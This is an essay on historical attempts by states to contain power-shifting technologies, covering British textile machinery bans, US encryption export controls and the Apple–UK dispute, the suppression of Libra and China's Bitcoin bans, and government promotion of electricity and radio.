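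Even these gaps overstate the laws' effect, because the machines would have taken time to spread anyway. The American War of Independence interrupted trade for eight of the 21 years, and American mills had to compete with cheap British cloth. Juhász and Steinwender report evidence that wars and blockades helped some countries build modern manufacturing by keeping out foreign goods. But they cite work suggesting that such protection was not enough without access to technology, so an effective ban on machines could have mattered.

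By 1843 the ban gave British manufacturers only a tiny advantage, if Gladstone's arithmetic was right. Foreign manufacturers paid 20 to 30 percent more for Belgian machines than their British competitors paid for English ones. Without the ban they could buy English machines, but transport and import duty would reduce their saving to 5 to 10 percent. Machinery accounted for at most 5 percent of the value of the finished goods, so the saving was at most a quarter to a half of one percent of that value. Gladstone was arguing for repeal, and he ignored any difference in quality. But even the 50 percent premium foreigners had paid when they depended on smugglers comes to no more than 2.5 percent of the value of the goods.

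The ban also helped create competitors. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a boom year. When Britain relaxed the rules for cotton machinery, workshops in Zurich stopped making it because they could not compete with Lancashire.

The ban probably stopped many sales by British firms, although Gladstone called it "nugatory". British machine makers told him that repeal would bring Lancashire orders worth £300,000, ten times what they expected otherwise. Foreign mills probably got similar machines from Belgium or France instead. If so, by the 1840s the ban had more effect on who built the machines than on who could use them. It is most likely to have caused a useful delay before about 1800, when few people outside Britain could build or run the complicated machines.

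### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the state try to contain it?** Yes, but only abroad. Much of the pressure came from manufacturers protecting their profits, which would not by itself count as containment. The laws qualify because they also aimed to stop rival countries from outproducing Britain.
2. **Did it control its own population?** It let Britons use the machines freely and failed to keep skilled workers in the country. At least 300 British mechanics were working around Philadelphia by 1812.
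3. **Did it deny the technology to rivals?** No. France and the United States were spinning cotton by machine before 1800, and by 1841 most industrial countries in Europe were building their own machinery.
4. **How long did the result last?** The limits on artisans stayed in force for 105 years and the ban on cotton machinery for 69. The delay was much shorter, at most about five years for the jenny in America and 21 for the water frame.

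## Cryptography

After the Second World War, the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption shifts power because governments learn a great deal about their rivals by intercepting messages, and they lose that source of knowledge if they cannot read them. Encryption came to consist mostly of mathematics and software, which made it harder to inspect at a border than the machine parts that British customs officers had struggled to identify.

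The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Before the 1970s, government agencies employed most of the people who understood encryption. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, calls this "a monopoly in practice if not in law".

### What public-key cryptography changed

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had always needed to share a key first, for example in a codebook sent by courier. Armies could afford couriers, but it was impractical for a shop to send one to every customer. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say.

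**Toy example.** Anna and Ben openly agree to use the numbers 2 and 11. Anna secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, and sends Ben the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 8. Ben secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, and sends Anna the remainder, 5. Anna raises Ben's 5 to the power of 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Ben raises Anna's 8 to the power of 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the key 4, although neither sent it. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 8 and 5, and could find the secret numbers by trial and error. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a way to do this fast enough on an ordinary computer.

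Private individuals could now keep their messages secret from a state without meeting first or trusting a courier. In 1977 three researchers at MIT, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, devised another public-key system, called RSA. They offered a technical report on it to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests, according to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

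### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that it and its authors might be prosecuted under arms export laws. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to host him at a conference. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA.

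Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Schwartz found nothing in the rules on classified information, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that prevented it. The government might argue that a public talk "exported" a weapon, but he doubted such a case would survive a First Amendment challenge. He said Stanford would defend Hellman in court but couldn't go to jail for him. Hellman gave the talk that October on behalf of two students, who stood beside him on stage, and the government prosecuted nobody.

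In 1978 the NSA tried to contain cryptography through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. The NSA obtained secrecy orders against a Seattle group that had designed a voice scrambler and against George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor whose case appears in the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The inventors protested, and officials lifted the orders within the year. Secrecy orders were poorly suited to containing cryptography because they did not affect researchers who published without seeking a patent.

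The NSA's new director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, had started work the day Meyer wrote his letter. Inman was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, since he thought its only buyers outside government were drug dealers. He went to California to ask why, and learned that the academics expected businesses to need encryption for their computers.

Inman still wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act and its "born secret" rule. An internal NSA history says that his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and President Carter's administration cared about academic freedom. When Congress passed the nuclear law, the government already owned nearly everything it covered, whereas the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material. Inman settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send papers to the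 NSA for comment before publication. It lasted about ten years.

### Encryption as a munition

The government had more success with export law. After the war it put all encryption on the list of munitions, whatever its strength or purpose. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was awkward for companies that sold through dealers. The State Department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

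*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) argues that these rules kept strong encryption from Americans as well as foreigners. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It had to build security into a product from the start, so a separate version for the home market was expensive and also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Most companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone, which let officials restrict strong encryption at home without a vote in Congress.

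Officials also tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. This worked badly because a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message. Under a 1992 deal, the NSA and the Commerce Department promised quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in roughly a month. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, so the same computer would need more than 5,000 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a special-purpose machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

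Even 40-bit encryption was inconvenient for the NSA. Its equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, which was difficult if they were encrypted. A few encrypted messages would stand out as interesting, but recording a large number would fill the disks.

### Clipper and PGP

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Under a scheme known as key escrow, two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to tap a line could ask for both halves. Nobody had to buy a Clipper chip, so the proposal was not containment in itself, but officials hoped the chip would crowd out encryption they could not read. They promised easier export licences for products that used it.

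New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes the alliance of companies, privacy groups and technical experts that fought the government's encryption policies. Clipper was easy to criticize because foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that users could get around the escrow while keeping the encryption. The government adopted Clipper as an official standard, but hardly anyone bought it.

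In 1991, a programmer named Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were much longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

Diffie and Landau suspect that the publication of PGP's source code as a book had something to do with it. MIT Press had printed the code, the program's text as programmers write it, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge MIT's right to sell the book abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it. A conviction would have frightened other programmers, but it could not have taken PGP out of circulation.

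### Bernstein and the retreat

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The department said he did, for both the program and his academic paper about it. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

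That December President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. Commerce normally gives some weight to whether foreigners can get a product elsewhere, but the new regulations excluded encryption from the exception for software already available abroad. The State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce with the work, and Diffie and Landau recall a feeling that little of substance would change.

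Bernstein sued over the new rules too. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with him by two votes to one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the majority objected to three features of the licensing system:

- A scientist had to get a licence before publishing source code online, though not, for the most part, before printing it on paper.
- Officials could refuse whenever they thought an export might not suit "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which set almost no limit on their discretion.
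- They had to decide within 90 days or pass the application to the President, who had no deadline. The applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

The ruling stood for less than five months. In September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government changed the rules again before the court could rehear the case, and the judges sent it back to the district court in April 2000, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records. The suit ended in 2003 without a final decision from the appeals court.

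The new rules of January 2000 let companies export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Some controls remained, especially on sales to embargoed countries, but the computer industry regarded the change as a victory.

### Why the government gave way

Publication made every later control easier to evade, but it can't have been enough to end them, since the mathematics had been public for more than twenty years by 2000. In that time few people encrypted anything. Inman later said there was supply but no demand. Diffie and Landau blame the export rules, but also the difficulty of adding encryption to existing systems and the small benefit it gives until nearly everyone has it. Neither account is neutral, since Inman ran the NSA and Diffie helped invent the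 technology.

The First Amendment protected researchers from the beginning. It was one reason a law against publishing looked hopeless, because, as Hellman pointed out, researchers could give a hundred talks before submitting a paper. Its role in the government's decision to relax its rules in 2000 is less clear. The government rewrote the rules while a rehearing was pending and was especially generous to published source code, so it may well have been trying to avoid a binding ruling against it.

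But the courts had not all agreed. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington had ruled for the government against Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export source code on a disk. The Ninth Circuit's opinion also relied on the fact that people read source code, so it gave little protection to the finished programs that companies sold. AI models could lack protection for the same reason, because nobody can read a model's weights as they would read source code. This could matter now that the government has applied export controls to an AI model.

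Commercial demand better explains why the government freed finished products for export. In 1950 an export ban cost American firms little, because they had few foreign customers for encryption. By the 1990s most potential customers were abroad, and the growth of online shopping made them want it. If an American firm could not supply it, a European or Asian one might. Like the British machine makers who had complained about Belgium, American firms had a strong argument that the ban was building up their competitors.

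Of these causes, trade probably contributed most to the change in 2000. Constitutional law mattered more in the earlier stages, because it stopped the government from controlling ideas and left it trying to control products. The government then faced opposition from a large industry, a more powerful opponent than a few professors.

The loss may also have harmed the intelligence agencies less than they had expected. Encryption protects a message in transit but not the devices at either end, and it often does not hide who contacted whom. Hellman observes that people still choose bad keys and make other mistakes that expose their messages. Inman says that less foreign traffic became unreadable than the NSA had feared. Outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced the decision, since the agencies had good reason not to discuss it.

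### Apple, the FBI and the British order

The US government did not bring the controls back after the attacks of September 2001, though the attacks gave it an obvious occasion to do so. The following year, Diffie and Landau published an article titled *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

The next major dispute was about phones. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode. It refused, saying the software would endanger every other iPhone. The day before a hearing in March, the Justice Department asked for a postponement to test a method an outside party had offered. A week later it said it had got into the phone's data, and it dropped its demand on Apple. No court decided whether the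 government could force a company to weaken its own product.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows something close to this. The Home Office can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires the company to be able to hand over data when officials have a warrant. The company is not allowed to reveal the notice. In January 2025 the Home Office served one on Apple. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that a court filing based on "assumed facts" described the notice as covering iCloud users worldwide.

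Apple responded in February by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from Britain. This optional setting encrypts a customer's stored data so that Apple cannot read it. After the order leaked, President Trump compared it to something one would hear about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, objected on behalf of American users. The Home Office replaced the order with one that covered only British users, and the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints dismissed Apple's case in October 2025 (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Apple has since challenged the newer order (Singh, *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*, August 2026).

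On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had served a notice. The judges found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*), but kept its contents secret for now. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, when Apple will argue, among other things, that the Act does not let the government regulate the security a company offers its customers.

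The notice remains in force in the meantime. British users still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection, but Apple's messages and video calls remain encrypted there, and Apple says it has never built a backdoor (TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*). Britain has thus denied its own population one product but left them several others that serve a similar purpose. American pressure on behalf of American users seems to have narrowed the order more than Apple's court challenge had by then.

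### Defeat or a change of method

The NSA had never relied on bans alone. In the 1970s it took part in designing the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM developed and banks adopted widely. Inman said in 1979 that the charge of tampering was "totally false", but declassified documents have since shown that the NSA pushed to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The NSA and IBM settled on 56.

The NSA also reviewed applications for research grants. It approved the application for the grant that paid for Rivest's work on RSA, and complained in its own history that he had worded it too vaguely for anyone to spot the danger. When Adleman applied for a grant in 1979, the NSA offered to fund his work directly. He refused because he feared that the work would then become secret. Corrigan-Gibbs thinks that standards and funding gave the NSA more influence than its attempts to stop publication did.

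The policy of keeping encryption scarce failed as containment, and the government gave up most of it while it still wanted to read foreign messages. Those who call this retreat a change of method are right about intelligence gathering, which never depended entirely on scarcity. But helping to write a standard or finding another source of information does not limit who may use encryption.

Some officials also came to support the spread of encryption, which they had once opposed. Inman says that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption to American companies. He cites the theft of F-35 fighter design data as evidence that weak commercial security harms the country. American companies now had so many secrets to protect that wide adoption of encryption also served the state.

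### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the state try to contain it?** Yes. The United States tried threats, secrecy orders and export licences, and promoted its own escrowed chip as an alternative. Britain is still trying with respect to one Apple service.
2. **Did it control its own population?** Partly, and mostly by indirect means. Export rules led American companies to sell weak encryption at home, but the government could not stop researchers from publishing or programmers from giving strong encryption away.
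3. **Did it deny the technology to rivals?** It limited what American companies could sell them. It could not deny them the mathematics after 1976, and foreign firms could build products from it.
4. **How long did the result last?** The practical monopoly on knowledge ended in 1976 and 1977. Strict export controls lasted until 2000 and probably delayed everyday use of strong encryption, but weak demand makes it impossible to say by how many years.

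## Private digital money: Libra and Bitcoin

A government that issues the money people use can influence interest rates, raise revenue by creating more of it, and cut opponents off from payments. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, and Libra, which Facebook announced in 2019, both relied on public-key cryptography to let people pay each other in a currency no state had issued. American regulators stopped Libra before anyone could spend it, without a new law. China has outlawed nearly all business in Bitcoin, yet computers there still do a fair share of the work that keeps Bitcoin running.

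### What Facebook planned

On 18 June 2019 Facebook and 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber, announced Libra, a currency for "billions of people". They hoped to launch it in the first half of 2020, according to the Libra Association's *Introducing Libra* (2019).

Libra was a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer backs with other assets to keep its price steady. Customers would buy Libra with ordinary money, which would go into a reserve of assets such as bank deposits and short-term government debt. They could later exchange their Libra for cash. Because the reserve would hold dollars, pounds and other currencies, Libra's value would follow their average (Fortune, 2019). A Facebook subsidiary, Calibra, would provide an app for storing and sending Libra. The partners formed an association in Switzerland to manage the reserve and the blockchain, the shared record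 of who owned what.

### Why central banks saw a threat

According to Ledger Insights, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had judged in several reports that cryptocurrencies were too small to pose serious risks. Libra changed that assessment because Facebook already had about 2.4 billion users. The G7 governments set up a Working Group on Stablecoins. Its report, *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins* (2019), describes how a private currency of that size could weaken a central bank.

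As a simplified example, suppose Libra paid its holders the interest earned by its reserve, and one country's currency made up a tenth of the basket. If that country's central bank raised interest rates by 2 percentage points, people with savings in Libra would earn only about 0.2 points more. If its currency were not in the basket, they would earn nothing more. The central bank would therefore have lost much of its influence over those savings.

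The working group thought the danger was greatest in countries with unstable currencies, where people might prefer Libra even if it paid no interest. Governments there would lose revenue from issuing money, and in a crisis savers could move out of the national currency faster than officials could react. People in some countries already save in dollars for similar reasons. A government worried about dollars can talk to the American government, but it would have no other state to negotiate with over a private coin.

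### How governments stopped Libra

The first demands had no legal force. On 2 July 2019, Democrats leading the House Financial Services Committee (2019) asked Facebook to stop work on Libra while Congress considered it. They feared a Swiss-based financial system that would rival the dollar, and cited Facebook's record on privacy. In September the French and German finance ministers declared that "no private entity can claim monetary power" (reproduced in Talmon, 2019, *Germany opposes Facebook's Libra currency on grounds of State sovereignty*). The ministers also urged European central banks to work faster on public digital currencies.

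Facebook's partners were easier to pressure. PayPal left in early October. Days later, two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that if they stayed, regulators would scrutinize all their payment business, including the parts unrelated to Libra. The Treasury had reportedly also asked these companies how Libra would fit with their controls on money laundering. All three left, as did eBay (Bacina). According to Banking Dive, the partners had signed only nonbinding agreements and had not yet had to pay the $10 million each had agreed to invest, so leaving cost them little. The senators could not order an investigation themselves, but the companies needed regulators' goodwill for their main business and so had good reason to take the warning seriously.

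The G7 working group reported that same month that no global stablecoin should begin operating until its sponsors had dealt with the legal and financial risks. This statement, too, was not binding. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then promised Congress that Facebook would not help launch Libra anywhere unless all US regulators approved. His promise meant that any one of them could stop Libra by withholding approval, without having to prove it was illegal.

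The Libra Association tried to meet the objections. Its *White Paper v2.0*, published in April 2020, added coins tied to single currencies, strengthened compliance rules and reserve protections, and dropped a plan to eventually let anyone help run the network. The association renamed itself Diem that December. It had first sought approval in Switzerland, but in 2021 it moved to the United States to concentrate on a dollar coin, according to Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*.

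The Federal Reserve had direct legal power over the project because it supervised Silvergate, the California bank that was to issue the coin. In the summer of 2021 Fed officials told Silvergate that they were uneasy and could not promise to allow the coin, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg’s stablecoin ambitions unravel with Diem sale talks* (Baker, Hamilton and Kharif, 2022). The bank could not safely go ahead without that assurance. Calibra, by then called Novi, had licences or approvals in nearly every state, but five Democratic senators pointed out in a letter that October that these did not amount to the approval Zuckerberg had promised to wait for (U.S. Senate, 2021).

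Diem sold its assets to Silvergate in January 2022 for $182 million (DW, *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*). In *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* (2022), Levey wrote that a senior regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the US government had seen, but that talks with federal regulators had made clear it could not go ahead. Levey had an interest in blaming the regulators, but his account fits what they said publicly. In November 2021, a group of senior financial regulators had warned that combining a stablecoin issuer with a large company "could lead to an excessive concentration of economic power".

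Meanwhile, smaller companies were issuing dollar stablecoins and growing quickly under much looser supervision. Stopping Libra, which had waited for permission, would have been odd if the government had cared only about the safety of stablecoins. Officials seem to have worried more about Facebook's size and record, which makes Libra a good example of a state containing a private company because of the power it might gain.

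### Why Bitcoin had no company to press

Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released Bitcoin's software in January 2009 and later disappeared from public view. Bitcoin has no issuer, reserve or head office. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger, and anyone can join by running the software.

Miners add new transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks. They use specialised machines to make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find an answer adds the next block and receives new bitcoins. The software adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average.

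Suppose a miner has 1% of the Bitcoin network's computing power and therefore earns about 1% of the new bitcoins. A government then shuts down other miners who hold half of the network's computing power, which raises his share to 2%. Blocks appear every twenty minutes instead of every ten until the difficulty adjusts. Once they return to every ten minutes, he earns twice as many bitcoins as before without having bought any new machines.

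A national ban therefore makes mining more profitable everywhere else, unless the price of Bitcoin falls too far. To end mining completely, governments would have to act together or make Bitcoin nearly worthless.

Governments can still act against the businesses around Bitcoin. Most people need an exchange to buy it and a bank account to pay the exchange, and exchanges and banks both need licences. A large mine is also hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity. China has restricted exchanges, bank payments to them, and mining.

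### China's bans

In 2017 the Chinese authorities banned companies from raising money by selling new digital coins. Baker McKenzie's *China's central bank declares all cryptocurrency transactions illegal* (2021) describes how they extended the ban to mining. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, demanded an end to Bitcoin mining, and local governments in regions including Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and Yunnan followed with their own measures. That September the economic planning agency and other departments listed mining as an industry to eliminate (Global Times, 2021).

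The People's Bank of China and nine other bodies also declared virtual currency business illegal. Their *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* forbids banks and payment companies to handle such business, and internet companies to host or advertise it. It also bars foreign exchanges from serving people in China, and their staff there can face prosecution. The notice does not expressly forbid owning bitcoins, but it warns that courts may treat investments in them as void and leave investors with their losses.

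The stated reasons for the ban were mostly fraud, gambling, money laundering and financial instability, which would justify tight regulation of any speculative market. The ban is therefore less clearly a response to a threat to state power than the campaign against Libra was. But the notice also cites the fact that no monetary authority issues these currencies, and says they must not circulate as money.

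The mining ban at first cut the network's computing power sharply, to a low of 57.47 exahashes per second (about 57 billion billion guesses a second) on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 193.64, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11. These figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which also estimated each country's share of the computing power.

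| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | about 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The American share had been 10.6% in January 2021 and had doubled by June, so the ban accelerated a shift that was already under way. Many miners moved from China to Kazakhstan, where the electricity supply could not meet the added demand. After repeated power cuts, the Kazakh government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones.

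China's reported share is less reliable than the global total. It jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22.3% in September, although nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners never stopped and hid their location by routing their connections through other countries. If so, the ban removed less mining than the August figure suggests, though the fall in the global total shows that many machines did go offline.

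Mining in China has continued since then. China had about 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining power at the end of October 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025), and 12% at a later count reported in Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026). Because the network had grown, that 12% came to about 114 exahashes per second, twice the world total on the lowest day of June 2021. Much of the growth came from better machines.

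In February 2026, eight Chinese agencies replaced the 2021 notice with a new one that kept the ban. Liao, Xia and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that Chinese companies now also need approval to issue virtual currencies abroad, even through foreign companies they control. No one, Chinese or foreign, may issue a yuan-pegged stablecoin abroad without permission (Xinhua's *China tightens regulation of virtual currencies, real-world asset tokenization*). China could enforce this rule against a company with staff or assets on the mainland, but would struggle to enforce it against a company without them. China allows more in Hong Kong, which licenses exchanges and is developing rules for stablecoins. Liao and colleagues see Hong Kong as a testing ground that gives China some presence in the industry.

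### The American turn to adoption

The United States never tried to ban Bitcoin, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to keep a strategic reserve of it. The government had usually auctioned the bitcoins it confiscated in criminal and civil cases, but it would now keep them in the reserve. Officials could buy more only if this cost taxpayers nothing. This is adoption on a small scale, since officials estimated that the government held about 200,000 of the 21 million bitcoins that can ever exist.

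Stablecoins got a full legal framework. Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025 with votes from both parties. It lets banks' subsidiaries and other approved companies issue stablecoins, and makes it a crime for anyone else to issue them in the United States. An issuer must:

- hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as bank deposits or short-term US government debt, for every dollar of coins
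- publish the make-up of its reserve every month
- be able to freeze coins when a lawful order requires it
- pay no interest to people who hold the coins.

The main rules take effect by January 2027. In December 2025 the federal regulator of national banks conditionally approved trust bank charters for five digital-asset firms, including Circle, one of the largest stablecoin issuers. Banks have since lobbied to stop crypto exchanges from offering rewards that work much like the forbidden interest.

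### Containment or an extension of the dollar

The GENIUS Act restricts who may issue private money, so it meets the basic definition of containment. But most of its rules resemble ordinary bank regulation, and Congress wrote them to let an industry grow. The clearest example of containment is the rule for listed companies whose main business is not finance, which may issue a stablecoin only if the Treasury secretary and the heads of two banking regulators all agree that this would not endanger the financial system. Facebook's parent, Meta, would have to pass this test if it tried again. Privately owned technology companies do not face the same rule.

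Accepting stablecoins also benefits the United States in a way that accepting Libra would not have. When someone in Argentina swaps pesos for $100 of a dollar stablecoin, the issuer may put that $100 into US government debt. The buyer has then in effect lent money to Washington and moved savings out of Argentina's currency. The G7 working group feared this loss of monetary control in 2019, but now the coin strengthens the dollar and other countries lose control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promoted the Act by saying that stablecoins would support the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency and raise demand for US government debt.

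The Act is therefore best understood as using private money to extend the dollar while restricting the companies most likely to become too powerful. Meiji Japan made a similar choice when it promoted industry under owners close to the government. Strategy may not be the only motive, since crypto companies were major donors in the 2024 elections and a business linked to Trump's family has issued its own stablecoin. European governments have leaned towards a public digital euro, while Trump has forbidden federal agencies to create a digital dollar.

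### A company and a dispersed network

Libra relied on a bank to issue it, partners with other businesses to protect, and executives whom Congress could summon. Officials could put pressure on any of these without touching the software. The association had published its early code for anyone to copy, and former Diem engineers later used parts of the technology to build new blockchains. But copying the code did not give anyone Facebook's users or a reserve that the public trusted, which were what made Libra a threat.

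Bitcoin users can still make payments after losing an exchange, a bank or a whole country's miners. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem for governments because people can keep running them without the developer.

Governments stopped Libra but not Bitcoin partly because Bitcoin was harder to stop and partly because it threatened them less. The G7 working group noted that Bitcoin's price swings had made it more an object of speculation than a means of payment, and few people set prices or draw wages in it. Nobody yet knows what a major government would do if a decentralized currency began to replace its own. The government could make that currency much less useful by closing exchanges and punishing shops that accepted it, even if it could never shut down the network.

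### Answers to the four questions

| | Libra | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the state try to contain it?** | Yes. American lawmakers and regulators did most of the work, with support from European governments | China did, in stages. The United States regulated the businesses around it and later started a reserve |
| **Did it control its own population?** | Yes. Nobody ever used the currency | Partly, in China. The ban closed legal businesses and drove out many miners, but others stayed or came back |
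| **Did it deny the technology to rivals?** | This was not the aim, though Zuckerberg's promise let American regulators stop the launch everywhere | No. China's ban sent miners to other countries, including the United States |
| **How long did the result last?** | The project ended for good in 2022, but within four years Congress had given other private dollar coins a legal route | China's ban is still in force, but the network's computing power recovered in about six months |

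## The internet and other technologies that governments promoted

Congress wrote its stablecoin rules mainly to let an industry grow, and governments have supported some far more important technologies even more strongly. Steam power and electricity changed which countries were strongest, and the internet changed who could reach the public, yet most governments wanted their own people to use all three widely. Governments usually introduced controls late and applied them to particular owners or uses.

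### Steam power and electricity

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies changed the ranking of states, and that the countries that used them most widely gained the most. Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that Ding disputes the widely accepted theory that a country rises by dominating the next big industry. American fears of Japanese electronics in the 1980s were based on that theory.

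A widely used technology could add more to national output than a fast-growing new industry. In a hypothetical economy, a new industry that makes up 3% of the economy and grows by 10% in a year adds 0.3% to national output. A technology that raises output by 1% across 80% of the economy adds 0.8%.

In Ding's account, Britain led the first industrial revolution because machinery spread through many trades, helped by many engineers and by mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures. Germany later had the more celebrated chemists, but American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of their economy. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a New Yorker article that Princeton University Press quotes.

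*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s. Daniel Drezner complains that the book is "devoid of politics". That omission makes the book less useful for testing the containment claim, because knowing which country spread electricity fastest doesn't tell us what its government wanted.

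Another reviewer, Victor Seow, finds that governments designed courses of study and coordinated suppliers throughout Ding's cases. Other evidence also suggests that governments wanted faster adoption. Lenin made electrification a central aim of the Soviet state in 1920. In 1935, when only about one in ten US farms had electricity, the US government began lending money to bring power lines to them.

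Drezner also notes that these shifts in power take decades, longer than even far-sighted politicians plan for. He raises this as a problem for applying Ding's theory, but it also helps explain why few rulers tried to contain steam or electricity. The gains went to so many trades that no single group looked ready to replace the ruler. There were exceptions, such as the Austrian emperor who feared railways. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think Ding should say more about "political firewalls against diffusion".

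Some governments eventually acted against the owners of electricity companies. By the early 1930s, a few holding companies controlled most of America's private electricity supply. In 1935, Congress passed a law that broke many of them up, partly because President Roosevelt objected to a few private owners having so much power. France and Britain voted to nationalise their electricity supply in 1946 and 1947, although post-war rebuilding and socialist policy explain this at least as well as any fear of the owners. All three governments still wanted people to use more electricity, and the industry had been growing for about half a century before they changed who owned it.

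### The US Navy's attempt to own radio

In June 2026 Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. He was opposing proposals for the government to own part of the large AI companies. If only the calls recur, and not control itself, the claim that states reliably contain technologies that shift power loses much of its support.

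Thierer also complains that American regulators controlled communications for much of the last century through ownership of the airwaves, licences, and rules on prices and entry. The history of radio supports both parts of his account.

Howeth (1963) explains in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that Britain dominated undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, and that by 1912 the only important radio company in the United States was a subsidiary of the British firm Marconi. Once the war had cut the cables to Germany, Americans depended on radio for business, diplomacy and news from that country. Howeth also reprints a draft law for national control of radio that already existed in 1905.

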